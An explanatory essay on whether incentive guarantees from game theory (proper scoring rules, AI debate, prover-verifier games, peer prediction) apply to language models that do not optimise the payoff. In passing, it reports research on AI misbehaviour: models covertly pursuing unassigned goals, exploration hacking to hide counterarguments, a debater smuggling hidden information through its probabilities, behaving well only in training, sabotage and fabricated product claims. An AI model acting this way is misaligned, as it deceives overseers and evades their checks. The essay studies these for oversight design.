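# Incentive Guarantees for AI Models That Do Not Optimise the Incentive

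## What an incentive guarantee promises, and to whom

An incentive guarantee is a theorem that players who maximise a given payoff will behave in a stated way, such as reporting honestly. Economists have long proved such theorems about auctions, votes and forecasts. AI safety researchers adopted the idea because people want to ask language models questions whose answers they cannot easily check, and a game in which honesty has the highest payoff seems to offer a way to get honest answers without checking them.

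Most of this work uses four families of game. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the payoff goes to the one that convinces a judge, who may be a person or a model. In a prover-verifier game, a prover writes solutions meant to convince a verifier, which earns its payoff by telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The consensus game queries the same language model in two ways, one to generate answers and one to grade them, and rewards agreement between the two. Peer prediction scores a report by how informative it is about the reports of others, so it doesn't require a known right answer.

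The theorems behind these games concern players who pursue the payoff. Developers instead trained most language models to predict text, and then to earn approval from human raters or pass automatic checks. Prompting such a model to take part in a debate gives it a role, but may not make it try to win.

### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

A game in the mathematical sense has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for every point where the player has to choose. A payoff is the number a game or scoring rule assigns to a player for what it did, and it usually depends on what the other players did too. A best response is a strategy that gives a player its highest payoff against a particular set of strategies chosen by the others.

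The prisoners' dilemma shows the easiest case. In the version from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two players who cooperate get 2 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, a best response to everything the others might do, and a player can find it without guessing what anyone else will do.

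Many games have no dominant strategy, so the usual solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. Suppose two hunters get 2 each if both hunt a stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hares, since neither hunter gains by switching alone. A proof that honesty is an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the players will reach it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something outside the game itself has to lead them all to expect the same equilibrium.

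In mechanism design, the designer instead starts from the behaviour she wants and looks for rules that produce it. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the central notion, incentive compatibility, in 1972, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007). A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting gives each player its highest expected payoff, either whatever the others do (honesty is then a dominant strategy) or when the others are honest (it is then an equilibrium). Many natural rules are not incentive compatible. For example, suppose the owner of a piano and a possible buyer each name a price, and trade halfway between the two whenever the buyer's is higher. The owner does better by naming more than the piano is worth to her.

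Every incentive guarantee has the form "if the players maximise this payoff, they will behave in this way". The proof gives no evidence that the players do maximise it. This hardly matters in textbook game theory, where the payoffs represent each player's own ranking of the consequences, whether those are money, victory or guilt. Players therefore prefer higher payoffs by definition. In a game for language models, the payoff is a number that a program computes, and whether anything in the model responds to it is an empirical question.

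Some papers state the condition openly. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves its peer prediction theorem for participants who "receive their respective scores" as payoffs. Other papers adopt the condition implicitly, as part of a theory they borrow. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes to analyse groups of language models with the economics of delegation, in which an employer designs pay for a worker whose effort she cannot see. It cites experiments in which models covertly pursued goals that nobody had given them. Even if that evidence is right, the models would not necessarily respond to the designer's payments. A model with a covert goal of staying in operation has reason to work for a bonus only if the bonus affects whether it stays in operation.

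### The forecaster and the squared-error penalty

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and has to report some number *r* between 0 and 1. Afterwards she pays the square of the distance between *r* and what happened, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. By her own belief the expected penalty is

0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = (*r* − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The 0.21 comes from the weather, and her report cannot change it. The other term is zero only when *r* = 0.7. An honest report therefore has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of 0.9 has an expected penalty of 0.25. The same algebra works for any belief *p*, with *p*(1 − *p*) in place of 0.21, so the honest report always has the lowest expected penalty. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a rule with this property strictly proper, and credit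 this one to a 1950 paper by Brier.

A forecaster who minimises the penalty reports 0.7, as the theorem predicts. A colleague with the same belief says 0.9 out of habit, perhaps because listeners have always liked a confident forecast. He keeps saying 0.9 and incurs an average penalty of 0.25. The theorem still holds, but it is of no use to people who listen to him.

A manager can still get good forecasts from people like him. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and she employs five forecasters, each of whom reports the same chance of rain every day: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their long-run average penalties are 0.57, 0.37, 0.25, 0.21 and 0.25. If she keeps only the forecaster with the lowest penalty, her staff's average penalty drops from 0.33 to 0.21, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

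She needs a pool that contains the right habit, and many days of results. After one day, the 0.9 forecaster has the lowest penalty if it rained, and the 0.1 forecaster has the lowest if it didn't. The 0.7 forecaster never has the lowest penalty after a single day, but after a hundred independent days, it has the lowest total penalty about 96 times in 100.

Keeping the best scorer also changes the incentives of any forecaster who responds to payoffs. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who believe an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9, and who care only about being picked. If both are honest, the first has the better score only when the event fails to happen, which she believes has a one in five chance. If she instead reports something above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she believes has a four in five chance. So the squared-error rule makes honesty the best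 policy when each forecaster bears her own penalty, but not when the penalties only decide who gets a prize. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a deterministic way of picking the winner gives strict incentives for honesty, and they fix the problem by using a lottery. Forecasters who report out of habit are unaffected. The original theorem therefore no longer applies when a designer switches from paying for scores to selecting on them, and whether that does harm depends on whether the forecasters respond to payoffs.

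### Incentive effects, selection effects and a test

The penalty-minimiser and the manager both get 0.7 from the same rule, but in different ways. An incentive effect is a change in a single system's behaviour because the payoff it faces, or believes it faces, has changed. A selection effect is a change in results because the payoff determines which outputs, models or weights are kept, whether or not any of them responds to it.

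We can test for an incentive effect by holding the system fixed, changing the payoff, and checking whether its behaviour changes. Suppose the forecasters' penalty becomes the absolute distance between report and outcome instead of the squared distance. For someone who believes 0.7, the expected penalty is now 0.7 − 0.4*r*, which is lowest at *r* = 1. The penalty-minimiser therefore moves from 0.7 to 1, while the habitual forecaster stays at 0.9. The manager, using the new penalties, dismisses the forecaster who says 0.7 and keeps the one who says 0.9. Her office's forecast changes with the payoff even though no forecaster in it has changed their report, so the test has to track an individual forecaster, not the office.

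The new payoff must also change which behaviour is best. Doubling the squared-error penalty would leave 0.7 as the best report, so a perfect optimiser would behave the same way as a model that was only following habit.

Labour economists have separated the two effects among people. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied a company that installs car windscreens and moved its workers from hourly wages to pay per piece. Output rose by up to 36%, depending on what he held constant. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more. Some of the rest came from keeping and hiring more productive people. (The version of the study that Lazear published in 2000 puts the whole gain at 44%.)

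*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports a later experiment designed to make this separation. The researchers advertised teaching jobs in Rwanda with either a bonus for the top fifth of performers or a fixed supplement of equal expected value. After schools had hired their teachers, the researchers unexpectedly drew lots again, so some people who had applied for fixed pay worked for the bonus instead, and vice versa. They could then hold recruitment constant by comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but were paid differently. In the second year, working under the bonus raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations. The total effect, including the bonus's effect on who applied, was 0.20.

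*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the same test to define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually on the right is an agent if it would run left when the cheese moved. But the mouse can adapt only if it finds out about the move. The paper distinguishes changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards without its knowledge, to which even an ideal agent cannot adapt. A payoff that changes in the experimenter's code but not in the model's input or training is a change of the second kind.

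Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. An installed thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy towards higher reward. The training process adapts to a change in the environment, but the finished policy generally does not. The manager's office and the single forecaster are related in the same way. Language models are more complicated because a frozen model, one whose weights do not change during the procedure under discussion, can still read about a new payoff in its prompt and answer differently, so its response has to be tested.

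*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to this definition on the grounds that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on "mechanism" variables, but they never specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The procedure can therefore find an agent under one description of a situation and none under another description of the same situation. The paper also objects that the procedure is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. Neither objection much weakens the more modest test of whether a particular change in payoff changed a particular system's behaviour.

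A new payoff usually reaches a language model as new text, which can change the model's behaviour for reasons other than the payoff. To limit this problem, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares the same model's work on the same task, such as an essay or a translation, under two prompts that differ only in the good outcome attached to success. Judges who cannot see the prompts decide which piece of work is better.

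*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a market simulation in which models wrote product listings. Invented features attracted buyers but also drew complaints that reduced the seller's reputation and sales. This penalty alone barely reduced fabrication. Fabrication did fall when a note, sent whenever the seller's score dropped, told the model to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. With a version of the note that stayed in view, the fabricated share of added features fell by 0.57 and 0.62 in the two models that had invented the most. Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest. But the effective note was sent only alongside the penalty, and when a version of it appeared in every round, sellers became honest even where lying carried no penalty. That looks more like a response to the wording than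 to the payoff.

### Where optimisation can enter

For any result from one of these games, then, it matters what did the optimising. There are five possibilities, and one system can combine several.

- Nowhere. A program computes the scores and nothing acts on them, as when a researcher prompts two models to debate and records who won. Good results here are evidence about the models' habits and the format of the game.
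- In an external solver, an algorithm outside the model that computes an equilibrium from the probabilities the model supplies. The solver pursues the payoff, and the model is a source of numbers.
- In a choice among outputs or models. The standard example is best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. This is the manager's method, and it can only find what the pool contains.
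- In training on the payoff, which adjusts the model's weights towards whatever scored well. The trained model may have acquired nothing more than a better habit, fitted to the old payoff and indifferent to a new one.
- In the model's own reasoning, when it works out from the rules which answer will score best and gives that answer. A model that does this across tasks and scoring rules is reward-seeking. Qiu and colleagues name this route and training on the score as the two ways in which their theorem could come to govern a model's answers, and of all five places it is the only one where a frozen model would itself pass the test of a changed payoff.

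## What the debate and prover-verifier theorems assume about the players

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise models on questions that their supervisors cannot answer. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides who won. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so neither can benefit by helping the other deceive the judge.

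Suppose two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, and leaves out other considerations such as beaches and weather. If both agents always choose the best available move, that line shows who would have won if they had explored every line. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

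*AI Safety via Debate* also proves a theorem about an idealised game in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation. Such a judge can decide the problems in the class P alone, and those in NP if an agent supplies a proof for it to check. A debate adds replies, replies to replies, and so on. When the number of moves can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

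A weak judge can settle a debate about how many primes there are below some enormous number by doing some addition and a single primality test. Alice states the total and how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and they continue until only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality.

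This argument contains two results. The first is that the debater on the side of the truth has a strategy that beats every opponent, so the verdict is right whenever that debater plays it, even if only out of habit. The second, the incentive guarantee, is that Alice has a reason to tell the truth at the start. It holds only if she is trying to win and expects Bob to find her lies. Both results assume unlimited computing power, since Bob has to know the true count in every range.

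In their one experiment, Irving and colleagues used players that pursued the payoff by design. Two copies of a search program, one assigned to lie, revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, which was a small neural network. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations against that same judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six.

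### Honest debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation behind her answer, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the computation is.

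The theorem guarantees completeness, meaning that an honest Alice convinces the judge of a true claim whatever Bob does, and soundness, meaning that an honest Bob stops her from convincing the judge of a false claim whatever she does. The dishonest player may have unlimited computing power. Human judgements are noisy, so a second protocol has Alice state the probability that people would accept each step. The judge then accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, a gap that repeated debates can widen. This protocol requires that a small shift in the probabilities of individual judgements shifts the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much, and the number of human judgements it needs grows with K².

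The theorem requires the player on the side of the truth to follow a fixed procedure correctly, which for Bob means finding a wrong step whenever there is one. Neither player has to maximise anything. The payoff matters only because training on it is supposed to produce players who follow the procedure correctly.

A player can also follow the procedure and still have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater usually has many winning arguments to choose from. In the noisy protocol, the judge tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can adjust them slightly to convey unrelated information and still win. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Her payoff is the same whether or not she does this, so it gives her no reason to stop.

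### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be infeasible because a model may have learned efficient shortcuts that would take about as much text as its training data to justify in human terms. A recursive debate, like the one about primes, avoids the problem because Alice only has to divide her claim into subclaims, and Bob picks one to pursue.

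*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that this fails when the debaters have limited computing power. When people debated physics problems, the dishonest side could often build a long argument containing an error that neither debater could find. For example, suppose a number is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show both debaters that it isn't prime, but Alice claims that it is. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these assertions is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the obfuscated physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail if a single step was wrong.

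In such a case, lying is easier than refuting the lie. The lie goes unrefuted even if both debaters try as hard as they can to win, so better motivation would not help.

### The prover-estimator protocol

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes Alice the prover and Bob an estimator, who only states probabilities and no longer has to find the flaw.

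1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into subclaims. Bob states a joint probability distribution over their answers. The program draws a set of answers from it and works out what they imply for the question. Alice gains the difference between the implied answer and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other.
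3. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, which has higher stakes.
4. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the draw.

Bob pays whatever Alice receives.

In the ten-interval example, Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. Bob knows it isn't, so he gives her answer a probability of 0 and she gets no initial reward. He then states that exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This agrees with his earlier 0, so she gains nothing from this step either. Each subclaim now has a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice bets that one of them is true and a person checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. She would have collected the initial reward if she had admitted that the number wasn't prime.

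But a dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a true claim that depends on ten true subclaims. Alice is then certain to gain 0.1, but no more. Whether this is worthwhile for Bob depends on ρ, the factor by which the stakes grow each round, which the designer chooses. With one level of subclaims, an honest Bob loses 1/ρ² to Alice. If ρ is 2, he loses 0.25 by being honest and only 0.1 by lying, so he lies. If ρ is 10, he loses only 0.01 by being honest, so he has no reason to lie.

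The protocol therefore works only for true claims that Alice can support with a ρ-stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. For a majority vote among scientific studies of which two-thirds agree, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. Alice loses if she has only an unstable argument for a true claim, so the protocol errs towards rejecting claims.

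The theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy, anticipating that Bob will play a best response to it. The theorem assumes that on nearly all questions Alice could give a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it correctly. Under that assumption, she answers more than a 1 − 5ε share of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium. This is an average over questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer to any particular one. Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

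Both players must optimise very precisely, each falling short of its best payoff by less than ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. For an error rate below 5%, with ρ = 4 and five levels, the permitted shortfall is about 1/400,000, even though the last round alone can be worth up to 1. Alice must also have a stable argument that she can answer on all but a similarly small fraction of questions.

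The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists for every Alice, but it gives no practical way to find him, because the algorithm that constructs him needs the true answers at every step. Three additional authors found an error in the theorem's original definition of stability, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

### A fixed procedure for the sceptic

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger result for the same class of problems. Alice must state her answer to every subclaim. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random by a prescribed rule. Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some assumption, and she lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers.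 A random pick from the two-thirds then finds a misreported one with probability at least 1/4. In general, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both players on every question. Bob's rule uses only Alice's stated answers and the agreed way of combining them. He doesn't need to know where the lie is or want to win, so an ordinary program could take his place. Of all these guarantees, this one weakens the least when the players are frozen models that do not optimise the payoff, because a false claim fails whatever Alice is trying to do. Getting true claims accepted still depends on her competence.

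The drawback is that Bob may need many debates to catch a lie. With ρ = 4 and five levels, his chance might be only 1 in 1,024 per debate, and he would then need about 3,000 debates for a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and recording the answers.

### Prover-verifier games and the order of moves

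A prover-verifier game has no second debater to look for flaws, so the verifier has to resist persuasion by itself. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the prover always argues for "yes". Its payoff rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", while the verifier's payoff rises with the probability it gives to the correct answer. In one example, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates and the verifier looks there. If there is no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one, and a good verifier rejects it.

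A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it of every correct "yes" answer, and sound if no prover can convince it of an incorrect one. Anil and colleagues ask which orders of moves lead to a verifier with both properties. A move here is the choice of a whole strategy (in practice, a network's weights), not of a single message.

- If the verifier sees the question before it chooses a strategy, it can simply adopt the strategy of giving the right answer, and it learns nothing about checking proofs.
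- If the prover commits first, the verifier will exploit any information in its messages. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information about the answer.
- If both choose at once, before seeing the question, a complete and sound verifier is part of a Nash equilibrium. But there can also be an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, since neither can start using a proof system alone.
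- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, every Stackelberg equilibrium gives a complete and sound verifier, and every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the verifier could adopt some complete and sound strategy. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves a matching result for a game with one helpful and one sneaky prover. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the correspondence to approximate equilibria with two provers.

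The prover is the follower here, so the guarantee requires this untrusted player to look as hard as it can for ways to deceive the verifier. If it doesn't, the verifier can get a perfect score by believing everything it receives. Anil and colleagues found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

### When the opponent does not look for the flaw

An honest debater's guarantees hold even if the opponent is weak or passive. In the game about primes, a truthful Alice wins whichever half Bob picks, and in prover-estimator debate she is guaranteed a minimum payoff whatever Bob does. But "honest" in these theorems means correct on every subclaim that comes up, so a sincere model that gets one wrong can lose.

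A false claim is much more likely to succeed against a passive opponent. Suppose Alice misreports a single number when counting the primes below about a million. It takes twenty halvings to reach that number, so if Bob picks halves at random, he finds it about once in a million debates. In doubly-efficient debate, if Bob never objects, the judge adopts Alice's answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that people follow the same rule after training, when no human judges take part, and trust Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object.

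In prover-estimator debate, suppose Bob believes whatever Alice says. She gives a false answer, he gives it a probability of 1, and she gets the full initial reward. In every later round she says his probability is about right, so she can't lose anything. She ends up with the same total reward as an honest Alice playing an honest Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's reward whether training has succeeded, but this works only if Bob is already close to his best response. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, which would help.

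Bob may also look for the flaw and fail to find it. Irving and colleagues warn that if one debater is much stronger, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute. They also describe how successful training could produce a passive Bob. Once both debaters are honest, there are no lies left to refute, so they may lose the skill, and one of them can then go back to lying and win for a while. (Whether learning settles down at all is a separate question, for a later section.)

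For untrained models, this makes Bob's ability to find flaws more important than his motives. If he reliably finds them, false claims fail even when Alice has no interest in the payoff. A developer could estimate how reliable he is by planting errors in arguments and counting how many he catches, though planted errors may be easier to find than errors hidden by a capable liar.

### From an honest equilibrium to an honest model

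Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how a developer might use a debate theorem to argue that a particular model is safe. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and the argument has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
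2. In any such equilibrium, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment.
4. In this setting, that many errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

A debate theorem supports the second claim if the human judgements are good enough. Applying the theorem to a trained model depends on the first claim, which needs three premises about training. First, models of realistic size must be able to play the equilibrium, which a theorem could show. Second, training must have settled at a point where further training brings little improvement, which developers can observe. Third, there must be no very different strategy that scores much better than the one training found.

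The last premise is the weakest. Buhl and colleagues cite a proof that equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but call it weak evidence about training large networks. They expect, though they call this "mostly a hunch", that the main obstacle will be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would score well, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it would rather people didn't know about. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but one of their ideas is to freeze Alice, train Bob further against her, and see whether her reward falls.

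None of these premises requires the model to want to win, or even to know the payoff. In this argument, the two models' weights are in equilibrium if neither model would score much higher with a different policy, so a habit of honesty that training happened to instil would be enough. But a habit can fail on new kinds of question, and a model might behave well only while it is in training. The third claim therefore relies on training that continues throughout deployment, with debates scoring every answer and action and the developer regularly updating the model on the results. This protects people only where the errors made between two updates can't do much harm, so the argument also needs the fourth claim.

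Buhl and colleagues concede that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They had in mind prover-estimator debate, whose corrected theorem makes the first claim harder to support. In the example with five levels, each player had to be within about 1/400,000 of its best payoff. Buhl and colleagues propose to use diminishing returns to show that training has settled, but a shortfall that small would barely be visible on a training curve.

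## What the peer prediction theorems say about the score and about the agent

A debate ends with a judgement that someone can make with confidence. Peer prediction is for questions on which nobody can.

### Paying for prediction instead of agreement

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method for product reviews. In its example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with probability 0.85 if the product is good and 0.45 if it is bad. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still give a probability of 0.54 that the next buyer will have a good one. If the review site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she does best to falsely report a good experience.

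Miller and colleagues have the site turn her report into a forecast of the next buyer's report, and score the forecast. The site knows the probabilities, so it turns a bad review into a forecast of 0.54 for a good review, and a good review into a forecast of 0.71. The buyer earns the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to what the next buyer reports. This is a strictly proper rule, like the squared-error penalty. If she is honest, she can expect

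0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69,

and if she lies,

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. The buyer can leave the calculations to the site if she trusts it to do them properly, but she has to care about the points. Miller and colleagues assume that raters "seek to maximize expected wealth", and they suggest that prestige on a website can serve as well as money.

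Honesty is not the only equilibrium, though. If all buyers report a good experience whatever happened, each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34. A buyer who reports a bad experience instead earns ln 0.54, or −0.62, so no buyer gains by deviating alone. Honest buyers average −0.63, so they would all be better off in this equilibrium, even though its reviews are useless.

The site also needs to know the probabilities in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum of 2004 removes this requirement by asking each respondent for her own answer and a prediction of how common each answer will be. Her answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. She also earns points for predicting accurately. Suppose 30% of respondents admit to shoplifting and the average prediction was 20%. Those who admit it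 earn ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, for their answer, while those who deny it earn ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The rule favours answers that are more common than people predicted. A shoplifter has reason to expect this of her own answer, because her own case is evidence that shoplifting is common, and the others don't have that evidence.

### The log-probability score

Qiu and colleagues use a language model to make the forecast. Each round has a source, a target and an expert. The source and the target are two participants who have answered the same question. The expert is a separate model, which may be much weaker, and it gives the probability of the target's exact answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

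log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

This is positive if reading the source's answer made the target's answer less surprising. The expert earns the sum of the two log-probabilities, so it does best on average by reporting its true probabilities. The target earns nothing in that round, but participants take turns in both roles and don't know which one they are in.

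Two judges each decide whether answers are correct. They both say "correct" for about 40% of the answers and both say "incorrect" for about another 40%. In the other 20%, each judge is the only one to say "correct" about half the time. An expert who knows these rates gives either verdict from the second judge a probability of 0.5 before seeing the first judge's verdict, and gives the matching verdict a probability of 0.8 afterwards. The first judge scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, when they agree and ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, when they don't, for an average of 0.19. When the expert's probabilities are exact, this average is the Shannon mutual information between the two reports, a standard measure of how much information one gives about the other.

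Without an expert, someone would have to estimate the mutual information from the reports themselves. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) notes that no fixed number of questions gives an exactly unbiased estimate, because the formula for mutual information is not a polynomial in the probabilities.

### The determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that avoids this problem. Write the joint probabilities of the two judges' verdicts as a table, with 0.4 and 0.1 in the top row and 0.1 and 0.4 in the bottom row. The score is the size of the table's determinant, ignoring its sign:

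0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15.

If the verdicts were unrelated, the determinant would be 0.

Now suppose the first judge doesn't always report its private verdict. It says "correct" with probability *a* when it privately thinks the answer is correct, and with probability *b* when it thinks the answer is incorrect. An honest judge has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The new top row is *a* times the old top row plus *b* times the old bottom row. The new bottom row is (1 − *a*) times the old top row plus (1 − *b*) times the old bottom row. Multiplying this out gives

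new determinant = (*a* − *b*) × old determinant.

Since *a* and *b* are probabilities, *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so no reporting rule can raise the determinant's absolute value above 0.15. If the judge flips a fifth of its verdicts at random, *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2, and the score falls to 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. If it always reports "correct", *a* and *b* are equal and the score is 0. If it flips every verdict, the determinant is −0.15, and its absolute value is again 0.15.

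The same argument works for any number of possible answers. A reporting rule is then a square table of probabilities whose rows each add up to 1, and the determinant of a product of tables is the product of their determinants. The absolute value of a rule's determinant is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the rule relabels the answers one for one. Garbling can't raise Shannon mutual information either, a property Kong calls information monotonicity.

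To turn the measure into a payment, Kong divides the questions into two groups and makes a table for each, counting how often each pair of verdicts occurs. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants. After scaling, each determinant is an unbiased estimate of the true determinant. The two estimates are independent, so the product of the scaled determinants is an unbiased estimate of the true determinant's square. With C possible answers, C questions per group are enough.

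Honesty is then a dominant strategy, but this is also true under a flat fee, where every report is a best response. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) therefore adds to the definition a second condition that a participant who believes the others are honest must expect strictly more from honesty than from an uninformative report. This condition rules out a flat fee, but the determinant payment meets it provided the private verdicts are related.

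Four questions are enough to give a payoff-maximiser a reason to be honest, because it cares about the expected payment. They are far too few for ranking judges, because the two honest judges in the example get a payment of exactly zero about 88% of the time. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) therefore treats the minimum number of samples for an unbiased estimate separately from how fast the estimate's variance falls as the number of samples grows.

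The table below compares the two scores for one judge's reporting habits when the other judge is honest. The log-probability score depends on whether the expert knows about the habit.

| Reporting habit | Determinant score | Log score, expert knows the habit | Log score, expert assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Flips a fifth at random | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Always says "correct" | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
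| Flips every verdict | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.64 |

### A fact about scores and an assumption about agents

Kong shows algebraically that no reporting rule has a higher expected payment than honesty, and assumes that "the agents want to maximize their payments in expectation". The conclusion that agents will report honestly requires both the algebraic result and the assumption.

The algebra holds regardless of what produced the reports. If a program flips a fifth of a frozen model's verdicts, the expected score falls, even though the model was given no information about the score. A developer who has both sets of verdicts and enough questions can therefore identify the unaltered set by its higher score, which is a selection effect. But the premise that agents choose their reports to maximise their expected score is false for anything that reports out of habit, like the forecaster who always says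 0.9.

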